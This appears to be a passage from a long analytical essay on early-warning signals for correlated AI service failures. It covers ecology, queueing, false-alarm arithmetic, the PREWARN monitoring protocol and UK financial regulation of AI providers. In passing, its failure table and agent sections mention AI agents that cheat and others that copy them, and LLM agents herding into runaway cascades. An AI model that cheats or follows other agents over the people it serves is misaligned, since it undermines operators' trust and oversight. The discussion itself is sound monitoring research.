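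Much of the problem is that records are short. With 20 observations and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.19, which could hide a substantial rise. Measuring once per second for an hour reduces the error to about 0.014. AI operators therefore have an advantage over ecologists, at least for quantities that can be measured as often as response times.

More data doesn't help if the method can't distinguish a trend from slower recovery. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated 12 simple growth and decay curves without tipping points and added two kinds of noise to each. Both variance and autocorrelation rose clearly in 11 of the combinations of curve and noise.

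Their quadratic growth curve shows how this happens. As the curve steepens, each window of data covers a wider range of values, and neighbouring points tend to lie on the same side of the window's average. Along the curve, the variance within a window grows about ninefold and the autocorrelation rises from almost 0 to almost 0.9, although the noise around the curve never changes. Usage of an AI service could follow such a curve for months. Subtracting the trend before calculating variance and autocorrelation removed every false signal in the simulations, and one that Jäger and Füllsack had found in global temperature data.

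### Nine lakes and ten beehives

Lakes are a classic example of tipping points because clear water can suddenly turn green with algae. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes, treating the microscopic plants and the tiny animals that eat them as separate communities. Only four of the 18 communities showed sudden shifts that followed small changes in conditions and left two distinct clusters of values. Others also changed abruptly, but apparently by some other mechanism, so theory gives no reason to expect slower recovery beforehand.

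O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether warning methods could distinguish records that preceded a tipping point from those that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had prepared the data in the way that worked best for each method. The best approach combined several species and was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, with wide margins of error that included 50%. A common method that tracks one species at a time was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

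A machine-learning model, EWSNet, flagged 92% of the monthly lake records that led to a tipping point, but it also flagged about 80% of the records that did not. A version trained on rescaled data raised too few alarms, catching only 12% of the records that led to a tipping point. Testing either version only on lakes that tipped, or only on lakes that did not, would have given a very misleading result.

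Researchers have had similar difficulty with beehives. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten honey bee colonies, five of which collapsed after a parasitic mite infestation. Mathematical models predict that recovery slows before a colony collapses, but in simulations a year of data was too short to show this reliably. Even in very long records, the signal became detectable only after about 1,600 days.

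Temperature sensors inside the real hives gave these results. Each score is, roughly, the chance that an indicator ranks a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, a useless indicator's score would have a standard error of about 0.19, so none of these results is clearly different from 0.5. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but often rose in healthy ones too. Proverbio and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether a system can slow down before it fails, whether the available data can reveal the slowing, and whether that information helps to predict the failure. The hives may slow down before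 they collapse, but the data are poor at revealing it and do little to help predict the collapse.

### Failures that give no such signal

Specialists are currently cautious about these signals. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review the theory and its applications and conclude that the theory has not yet been fully turned into a working forecasting tool. They advise treating the signals as evidence that a system's resilience may be changing, not as predictions of imminent collapse. Slowing down can also precede mild, reversible changes. In some models, recovery gets faster before a collapse, because the range of safe states shrinks while the pull towards its centre grows stronger. An alarm triggered only by rising autocorrelation would miss such a collapse.

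Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also list three kinds of transition that theory does not expect slowing down to precede:

- A sudden shock pushes the system out of its normal state, however stable that state was.
- A chance run of disturbances carries the system over the edge, although its stability has not changed.
- Conditions change too fast for the system to adjust, although it could have coped with the same change at a slower pace.

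Chance jumps may leave a different sign, called flickering, in which the system briefly switches to the other state and back before switching for good. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) simulated flickering in six systems and compared it with periods in which only the noise increased. Variance could barely distinguish the two, but a neural network trained on other simulations did much better. The network also recognised flickering in three real records, two of them the body temperatures of dormice before hibernation, but missed it in two others. An AI service that fails for a few seconds at a time before a long outage might show a similar pattern, although an operator would probably notice those failures anyway.

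AI failures can be sorted in the same way:

| Failure | What drives it | Would recovery slow down first? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update or the loss of a data centre | A shock | No |
| A traffic surge that sets off a retry storm | A shock, then feedback | Not because of the coming surge |
| Demand that grows towards capacity over weeks | Gradual loss of stability | Probably |
| Demand that outruns the provider's ability to add servers | Fast change | Perhaps too late to help |
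| A few agents that happen to cheat, and others that copy them | A chance jump, then feedback | No |
| Agents that gradually rely more on one another's work | Gradual growth of feedback | Possibly |

In the last case, slowing down would go with a rising branching ratio, since cascades take longer to die out as it approaches 1.

Many of the best-documented AI failures belong in the first row, including OpenAI's four outages in July 2026 and two of the three bugs behind Anthropic's loss of quality in 2025. Slower recovery would not have predicted when any of these failures would start, but it might have revealed a lack of spare capacity that made some of the outages worse.

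### Queues and retry storms

Overload is the most promising case for AI services because the mathematics of queues predicts slowing down. Suppose a server can answer ten requests a second, requests arrive at random, and users wait as long as necessary:

| Requests per second | Average number in the system | Variance | Time to clear 100 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 20 seconds |
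| 8 | 4 | 20 | 50 seconds |
| 9 | 9 | 90 | 100 seconds |
| 9.5 | 19 | 380 | 200 seconds |

Recovery takes ten times as long at 95% of capacity as at 50%. An operator who can see the load hardly needs slower recovery as a signal, but it would still be useful if some servers had stopped working unnoticed and the true capacity was unknown. The average queue length would also grow in that case, so, as with the beehives, the average may be as good a guide as the variance or the autocorrelation.

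Retries make the problem worse. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the same server receives 9.5 requests a second, and a user's software gives up on a request after nine seconds and tries again, up to three times. Once about 90 requests are waiting, new ones take longer than nine seconds, so the software sends them again. If every request used all its retries, the server would receive 38 requests a second, almost four times its capacity. In the simulation, traffic doubled for 200 seconds and then returned to normal, but the queue was still full ten minutes later. When the operator limited traffic to eight requests a second, the queue cleared quickly.

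Engineers call an overload a metastable failure when it sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which retries helped sustain more than half. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable failures.

Alvaro and colleagues calculated how long a full queue would take to return to its average length. This time rose sharply once the server allowed more than about 75 requests to wait, and they linked the rise to eigenvalues, the same quantities that determine recovery times near tipping points. This is the closest result to critical slowing down in computing services, though it comes from a model and describes recovery after a large disturbance. It can help engineers choose safe settings, but it doesn't show that a live service recovered more slowly before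 an outage.

A retry storm can also begin without any earlier change. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. The service recovered after one surge in traffic but never recovered after another. The settings were the same in both runs, so no measurement of the service before the surge could have shown whether it would recover. Measurements could, however, show how large a surge the service can survive. In the model, the storm disappeared if users' software waited longer after each failed attempt, or if the server answered new requests before retries.

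An operator can measure recovery more directly than most ecologists, who wait for natural disturbances. It can send a burst of extra requests at regular intervals and time how long the queue takes to clear. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend such experiments where possible because the results depend less on how noisy conditions are. The bursts must be small, since a large one could cause the failure it is meant to warn of.

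### Populations of AI agents

Groups of agents that respond to one another have the feedback that slowing down requires. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, some songs became extremely popular in ways that had little to do with their appeal. The agents generally followed the crowd far more than people do, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves. A high φ describes a weak tendency to correct errors, but the experiment did not test whether that tendency weakened further before a cascade.

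Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured autocorrelation directly in a simulated community of agents based on GPT-4o. The agents had to work for resources every day, could help or attack one another, and disappeared if they ran out. The researchers instructed about half of the agents in some communities to disregard a particular value, such as benevolence. They then estimated the distance between the community's stable population and the threshold below which it tended to collapse:

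| Value removed | Distance to the threshold (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

The last column gives −1/ln φ. Communities closer to the threshold had higher autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. With only four conditions, this exact order would occur by chance one time in 24. The autocorrelation is also based on deviations from an average, so a steady rise or fall in population could have increased it, as in the growth curves of Jäger and Füllsack.

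Even if the pattern is real, it shows only that fragile communities recover slowly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation only from runs that did not collapse, so their results cannot show whether a community recovers more slowly before it collapses. To test for early warning, researchers would need to gradually weaken a community's stability, record when the autocorrelation rose, and count false alarms in communities whose stability stayed the same.

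*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that AI models trained on their own output lose variety in a sudden jump, and that measures of variety give no sign of it beforehand. But recovery can slow even before an abrupt collapse, as it does in the equation dx/dt = r − x². The paper's argument therefore requires these models to follow a different kind of equation, which experiments would have to show.

The evidence for a tipping point in agents that carry out long tasks is weak. *World Model Science* (2026) reports 22 experiments in which stress on the agents gradually increased. The agents' errors changed from isolated mistakes to lasting ones that affected later steps, but this change had no sharply defined threshold. The amount of stress was of limited use in predicting failures, and part of the pattern arose because errors tend to persist once an agent has made them. Without a clear threshold,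 slower recovery might still show that the agents were coping less well, but there would be no theoretical reason to expect a sudden collapse to follow.

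## How far can an alarm be trusted?

All five signals can change when no failure is coming, so an operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely a failure is. That likelihood depends on how often failures happen as well as on how good the monitor is.

### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

Suppose that a systemic failure starts in 1 week out of 100. A monitor decides before each week whether to sound an alarm. It catches 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 weeks:

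- 100 weeks bring a failure, and the monitor sounds before 90 of them
- 9,900 weeks are quiet, and the monitor sounds before 495 of them

A failure therefore follows only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that come true = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With c at 90%, the formula gives these results:

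| Base rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 week in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 week in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Catching more failures hardly makes an alarm more trustworthy. A monitor that caught every failure would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

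An alarm can be useful even if a failure follows only 15% of the time. That is still 15 times the usual chance of a failure in the coming week, and the chance falls to about 0.1% when there is no alarm. The increased risk after an alarm may be enough to justify a simple precaution, such as postponing an update.

Nobody knows the base rate of systemic failure for AI. Even 150 weeks without one would be consistent with a rate of 2% a week, because at that rate a run that long would still happen about 5% of the time. The true rate could also be far lower, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 27% to almost zero.

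The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because most weeks are quiet, but this also takes time. An operator might set the threshold at the monitor's highest score in any quiet week so far. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that 59 independent quiet periods are then enough to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the rate were higher, the chance of 59 quiet weeks in a row below the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. For a 1% rate, the operator would need 299 quiet weeks, or nearly six years, and most providers would have replaced their models several times by then. The calculation also assumes that future quiet weeks resemble past ones. In Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

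Watching more indicators makes false alarms more common. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one sounds in a week without a failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who responded whenever any indicator sounded would be right about 2.5% of the time, even if the indicators together caught every failure. Real indicators usually depend on one another, so, as Gao notes, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5%, if they always sound together, to 50%, if they never do. Setting each indicator's rate at 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5% however the indicators are related, but each indicator will then miss more failures.

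### The prosecutor's fallacy

Engineers often look for warning signs by studying the hours before known outages, but this doesn't show how often the same signs appear with no outage following. Suppose errors rose before 16 of last year's 20 outages, and also in 10% of ordinary hours. Then they rose about 874 times with no outage following, and fewer than 2% of the rises came before an outage.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this kind of mistake to one made in a California trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But in a city of millions, other people might match it too, so a small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't imply a small chance that a matching person is innocent.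 The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

Another problem with warning signals is that some stable systems collapse purely by chance, and a study that selects only collapsed systems will include them. Boettiger and Hastings tested the effect by simulating populations that normally return to a stable size but die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 still died out. The paper gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, and 20,000 fits better with its statement that such collapses happened in 1% of simulations.

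One study took the records of 266 populations that had collapsed by chance, cut off each record just before the collapse, and measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down. Many of these populations had significantly stronger upward trends than populations that survived, although the same process had generated both. To die out by chance, a population has to shrink many times in quick succession, before its normal growth can restore it. During such a run, each measurement is close to the previous one and far from the average, which raises both indicators at the end of the record.

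Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to die out at the moment of the alarm. A stricter method, which checks whether the data fit a model of an approaching tipping point, found no sign of one in any of the 266.

The remedy is to also study systems that did not fail, as O'Brien and colleagues did with lakes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that prices became more variable before every known market crash it examined. But it also reports seven strong rises in variability in other periods, with no crash afterward.

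### PREWARN

PREWARN, the protocol that De Negri and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids these mistakes by including healthy cases and fixing the false-alarm rate first. They applied it to the looping responses described earlier. The protocol has three steps:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget, which is the largest acceptable share of healthy responses that raise an alarm. On one set of responses, set the monitor's threshold as low as the budget allows.
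2. Run the monitor with that threshold on a new set of responses and record the first alarm in each.
3. Check whether each first alarm came before or after the loop began, and compare the results with random alarms that have the same budget.

De Negri and colleagues gave each of three open models 3,630 prompts and collected ten responses to each prompt. In the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses ended in a loop. Another AI model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers corrected its labels.

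The usual measure of such monitors is AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a failing response a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table compares a rule that fires when a response hits the length limit with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The false-alarm budget is 5%:

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
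|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus | Classifier | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Classifier | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Classifier | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

Random alarms in looping responses came before the loop 25% of the time on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The classifier did better than these chance rates on all three models, but on Mistral it mostly detected loops that had already started.

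AUROC can't show these differences because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. To demonstrate this, De Negri and colleagues rearranged the classifiers' scores on Apertus in two ways. AUROC was the same in both cases, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop was at most 2% when they kept only the highest score in each response and about 95% when they shuffled the scores within each response.

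At one hospital, a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 when researchers counted all its predictions. For predictions made before doctors had ordered the first test or treatment for sepsis, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. The model had probably picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An AI monitor that uses support tickets or engineers' messages could likewise be detecting failures that people already suspect.

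A good result on familiar data may not carry over to new data. When De Negri and colleagues tested their classifiers on prompts from two sources kept out of training, the share of early first alarms fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. On Apertus and Llama, loops also tended to begin after a healthy response would have ended, so the classifiers may have relied partly on length.

Other AI failures may be harder to predict than loops. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use the first 20% of AI training runs to predict the rest. None of the methods they tried reliably identified the runs that would fail.

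PREWARN covers failures within single responses. A version for whole populations of AI systems would need several changes:

- It would need a written definition of the systemic failure and its onset.
- The budget would be the share of quiet weeks with any alarm, counting all the indicators together. Otherwise ten indicators could each stay within a budget of 5% and together sound in 40% of quiet weeks.
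- It would have to treat a week as one observation, however many systems it covers. A big news story can affect a thousand chatbots at once, so a thousand chatbots in one week may provide little more evidence than one.
- It would need many failures. PREWARN's main test had 116 to 315 loops per model. At one systemic failure every 100 weeks, collecting 116 would take more than 220 years.

Researchers would therefore have to test warning signals on smaller joint failures, such as simultaneous outages at two providers, or on simulated fleets of agents. Either would give them more data, but they would still have to show that a signal which precedes small failures also precedes large ones.

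### Earlier warnings mean more false alarms

A lower threshold makes a monitor sound earlier, but also more often when nothing is wrong. The PREWARN results show how quickly a warning can disappear as the budget shrinks. These are the classifier's median first alarms, in tokens before or after the loop began:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 253 before | 368 before | 57 after |
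| 5% | 172 before | 137 before | 108 after |
| 1% | 38 after | 250 after | 300 after |

An operator who can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of healthy responses would have a detector on all three models. The earlier calculation showed that alarms for rare failures need a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so an operator may have to choose between an early alarm and one that is usually right.

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, found a similar trade-off in living populations. They kept a single-celled predator in small tubes and fed it a fixed number of prey each day. In three groups of tubes they then reduced the food to nothing over 10, 15 or 20 days, and in a fourth group they kept it constant. An alarm sounded when an indicator rose above its own running average by one or two standard deviations:

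| Threshold | Earliest warning before the tipping point | False alarms with constant food |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 16 days | More than 50% |
| Two standard deviations | About 11 days | About 10% |

At the stricter threshold, the better indicators detected up to 65% of the collapses. The stricter threshold shortened the warning by about five days but removed most of the false alarms.

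The constant-food group makes this a better test than most, but only ten of its populations entered the analysis. The 10% false-alarm rate is therefore one population, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The rate also applies to only 20 days of monitoring. If each 20-day period carried an independent 10% risk, a population that stayed healthy for a year would have about an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. Clements and Ozgul warn that a fixed threshold becomes untenable over long periods.

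The operator also has to choose how far ahead to look. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to warn that an AI agent would fail within a chosen number of steps. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because the early steps of a run that will fail often look normal. The study measured lead time from the alarm to the end of the task, so some alarms may have come after the decisive mistake.

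### When combining indicators helps

Several weak indicators can make one good one if their errors are independent. Suppose that each indicator rises by one standard deviation before a failure, and that an operator averages four of them and sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the indicators follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Indicators | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| One | 26% |
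| Four, independent | 64% |
| Four, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair | 29% |

Four closely correlated indicators are barely better than one, since they mostly repeat the same evidence. It is easy to choose such indicators by accident. Five of the seven indicators that Clements and Ozgul used measured changes in population size, and three of those five were different ways of calculating how strongly each value depends on the previous one. Their best combination used the variability of population size and the average and spread of the animals' body sizes. Body size added different information because it changes when animals are short of food, whether or not the population has started to shrink.

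However, they tried all 127 combinations of the seven indicators on the same small set of populations, so the best one may have succeeded partly by luck. The same problem can arise when a method fits many weights at once. For example, Giglio and colleagues put all their financial measures into one regression, and it failed on new data.

An operator can also require two alarms to sound before responding. With the base rate of 1 week in 100 and indicators that each catch 90% of failures with 5% false alarms, the results depend heavily on whether the false alarms coincide:

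| Rule | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Alarms that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 9.8% | 99% | 9% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 0.25% | 81% | 77% |
| Both, if half their false alarms coincide | 2.5% | 81% | 25% |

The operator can test whether two indicators are independent by counting how often both sound in the same quiet week. If each gives a false alarm in one quiet week out of 20, independent indicators would sound together in one week out of 400, and indicators that share half their false alarms would do so in about one out of 40. Over 120 quiet weeks, the operator would see about three joint alarms if the indicators share half their false alarms, and probably none if they are independent.

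For AI systems, it makes sense to combine signals that have different causes. A rise in joint errors and a fall in benchmark scores may both come from one batch of hard questions. A new family of jailbreaks and slower recovery from bursts of traffic have less in common, so seeing both in the same week would be stronger evidence of a real problem. But different signals often precede different failures, and when they do, an operator who waits for both signals will miss most of the failures.

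### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct alarm. If the chance of a failure is p, responding is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

respond if p is greater than F / (M + F)

Suppose a company can respond to an alarm by moving its work to a backup model for a week, which costs $20,000. A failure costs $400,000 if the company has not moved and nothing extra if it has. F is then $20,000 and M is $380,000, so the company should respond whenever the chance of a failure is above 5%. It should act on the alarm from the first example, even though 85% of those alarms are false.

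If moving costs $100,000 instead, M falls to $300,000 and the threshold rises to 25%, so an alarm that comes true 15% of the time is no longer worth acting on. A stricter setting might catch only 60% of failures but have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its alarms would come true 38% of the time, which is enough. The average costs over 100 weeks are:

| Policy | Moving costs $20,000 | Moving costs $100,000 |
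|---|---|---|
| Never move | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Move at every alarm, sensitive setting | $157,000 | $625,000 |
| Move at every alarm, strict setting | $192,000 | $319,000 |
| Move every week | $2 million | $10 million |

Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, recommend basing alarm thresholds for financial crises only on costs. Economists more often choose the threshold that would have worked best on past crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that such thresholds partly fit noise and change whenever new data arrive, so an alarm may start or stop even though the risk has not changed. In simulations and in tests with two real crisis models, the cost-based thresholds were stable and, on average, did better on new data.

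The method needs a monitor that outputs accurate probabilities. Most monitors proposed for AI produce a score, and converting it into a probability requires the base rate, which nobody knows. An operator could check whether the decision changes across several plausible base rates. At a base rate of 1 week in 1,000, for example, only 2% of the sensitive alarm's warnings would be correct, and the company should ignore them even if moving costs just $20,000.

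Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object to including the base rate in the calculation, arguing that it makes the result too sensitive to small changes in policymakers' preferences. They prefer to weigh the share of crises missed directly against the false-alarm rate. Their concern is reasonable when nobody can say precisely how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the simpler method implicitly assumes a ratio. If a failure starts in 1 week out of 100, giving the two error rates equal weight amounts to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In the first case above, it was 19 times as bad.

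Costs also depend on timing. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists the timing and stability of signals among policymakers' needs. AI operators have similar needs. If moving to a backup takes two days, an alarm one day before a failure counts as a miss, and an alarm that switches on and off every few hours may cause several costly moves.

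### Predictions registered in advance

Forecasts of financial crises have often lacked fair tests. According to *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, economists often chose indicators to fit a crisis that had already happened, such as the Asian crisis of 1997, and so oversold their ability to predict the next one. Wang and Zong (2020), in *Are Crises Predictable?*, add that many studies define a crisis by an arbitrary cutoff, measure lead time poorly or not at all, and rarely check whether anyone could have used the warnings.

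Registering predictions prevents much of this. Before the test starts, the forecaster writes down what counts as a failure, when it begins, how far ahead the alarm should sound and what the threshold is. The forecaster then records a prediction every week, including the weeks without an alarm. To prove that nobody changed the files later, they can publish a hash of each one, a short code that comes out different if the file is edited. Zhao and colleagues used hashes to freeze their main test sets before they evaluated any model.

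A few registered successes can be convincing. If an alarm really sounds in only 5% of quiet weeks, it has a 1 in 400 chance of preceding two failures out of two by luck. But at one failure every 100 weeks, this test would take about four years. And if 100 teams each registered a useless alarm of this kind, there is about a 22% chance that at least one alarm would precede both failures. Someone therefore has to keep a list of all the registered alarms, including the unsuccessful ones.

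### Replays of past incidents

Replaying old data is a faster test. The tester feeds the data to the monitor in the order they arrived and notes when it would have sounded an alarm. The data must include quiet periods, and their proportion affects the result. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and sounds a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. If the replay contains one quiet week for every week before a failure, 95% of the alarms will be correct. In real use, where about one week in 100 precedes a failure, 15% will be correct. The tester should either replay the whole record or recalculate the result for the real base rate.

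When a monitor is tested by replaying past incidents, it should receive only the data that was available at the time. Status pages can show start times that were corrected later. OpenAI logged ChatGPT's outage of 3 September 2026 about 15 minutes after it began, so a replay that used the corrected start time would give the monitor information that nobody had yet. The tester should also set thresholds on earlier incidents and test them on later ones. Even then, a replay is weaker evidence than a prediction registered in advance, because the people who designed the monitor usually know which incidents happened.

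### Deliberate fault drills

In a fault drill, engineers cause a problem on purpose and see whether the alarm sounds before the service fails. They might gradually reduce the capacity of a test copy of the service, or let a shared search index fall behind on its updates. Drills can produce many failures in a short time, and the engineers know exactly when each one began. Boettiger and Hastings favour experiments with many repetitions because they include every system, whether or not it collapsed, and so avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

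A good drill resembles the experiment with declining and constant food. The engineers choose at random which periods will contain a fault, leave the others alone, and don't tell the people watching the alarm which are which. If they run 20 independent drills and the alarm sounds in time in every one, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of faults of that kind.

The result provides little evidence about other kinds of fault. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that even simple ecological models can collapse without any change in the usual indicators. Whether a signal appears depends on the details of the system and on which part the observer measures, and researchers often learn those details only after the collapse. Engineers can add a new fault to their drills after each incident that surprises them, but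 the drills still won't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

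## Who can watch for these signals, and what should an alarm trigger?

Nobody sees all the AI systems that might fail together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own work best but may never hear about weaknesses others have already found, probably because companies keep them confidential. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

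### Who can measure each signal

A provider sees its own traffic, errors and server loads, but not its rivals'. A customer can tell that its own results are getting worse, but not whether other companies have the same problem. An outside auditor can send test questions to public services and read their status pages, but cannot see real traffic. A regulator mostly sees what firms report, often long after the event.

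| Signal | What one party can measure | What needs data from several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Excess correlation | An auditor can put the same questions to many models | Whether systems in real use fail on the same cases |
| Failure clustering | Anyone can compare status pages | Exact start times and causes, with one definition of failure |
| Synchronized degradation | An auditor can test many services every day | A decline in ordinary use across many customers |
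| Change in hostile inputs | A provider can find a new family of attacks in its own traffic | Whether the same family has reached other providers |
| Slower recovery | A provider can time recovery on its own servers | Whether services that share a computing site are slowing together |

Pooled data can reveal a problem too small for any one company to notice. Suppose 25 banks each log about 100 chatbot errors a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault at their shared provider adds ten errors a week at each bank. A bank whose alarm sounds at 120 errors would catch the fault in only about one week in six. Together, the banks normally log 2,500 errors with a standard deviation of 50, so an extra 250 would stand out in the first week. This assumes that the banks count errors the same way and that their normal fluctuations are independent.

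### What financial authorities collect

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), describes this monitoring as still at an early stage. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Their surveys generally left out AI providers.

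The Board proposes indicators that authorities could use, including:

- the share of financial firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider
- the cost and time of switching to another provider
- the number of firms that use each popular model or source of training data
- firms' reports of incidents at their AI providers

Most of these indicators measure vulnerability. Incident reports could provide a warning if they arrived within hours, but a yearly survey would miss a correlation spike that lasted a few weeks. The Board found no direct indicator of whether AI makes markets move together, such as a stress test or a measure of how AI models interact. It cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. Researchers could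 use such outages to help estimate how much a market depends on one model.

In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, the top three model providers made up 18% of the providers that UK firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board. Surveys two years apart can't show when in that period concentration rose.

### The UK and EU regimes

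The UK has gone further than surveys. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in April 2025 a Bank of England committee named dependence on a few model and infrastructure providers as a possible systemic risk. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience, reinforcing existing expectations of firms.

The UK also supervises "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designated the first four in July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine.

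Designated companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). They must also keep the firms that rely on them informed, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). These duties apply only to specific services that the financial system depends on. Regulators should therefore hear quickly about a cloud outage that affects banks, but the regime doesn't require a separate company to tell them when its model starts giving worse answers.

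The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as critical third parties as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). From 2027, financial firms will also have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If those details include the underlying AI models, regulators could count how many firms depend on each one.

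Another gap is in how failure is defined. UK financial firms must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service. Shelby points out that a limit based on outage length doesn't cover a service that stays available while its answers get worse. He suggests that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they count it as failed.

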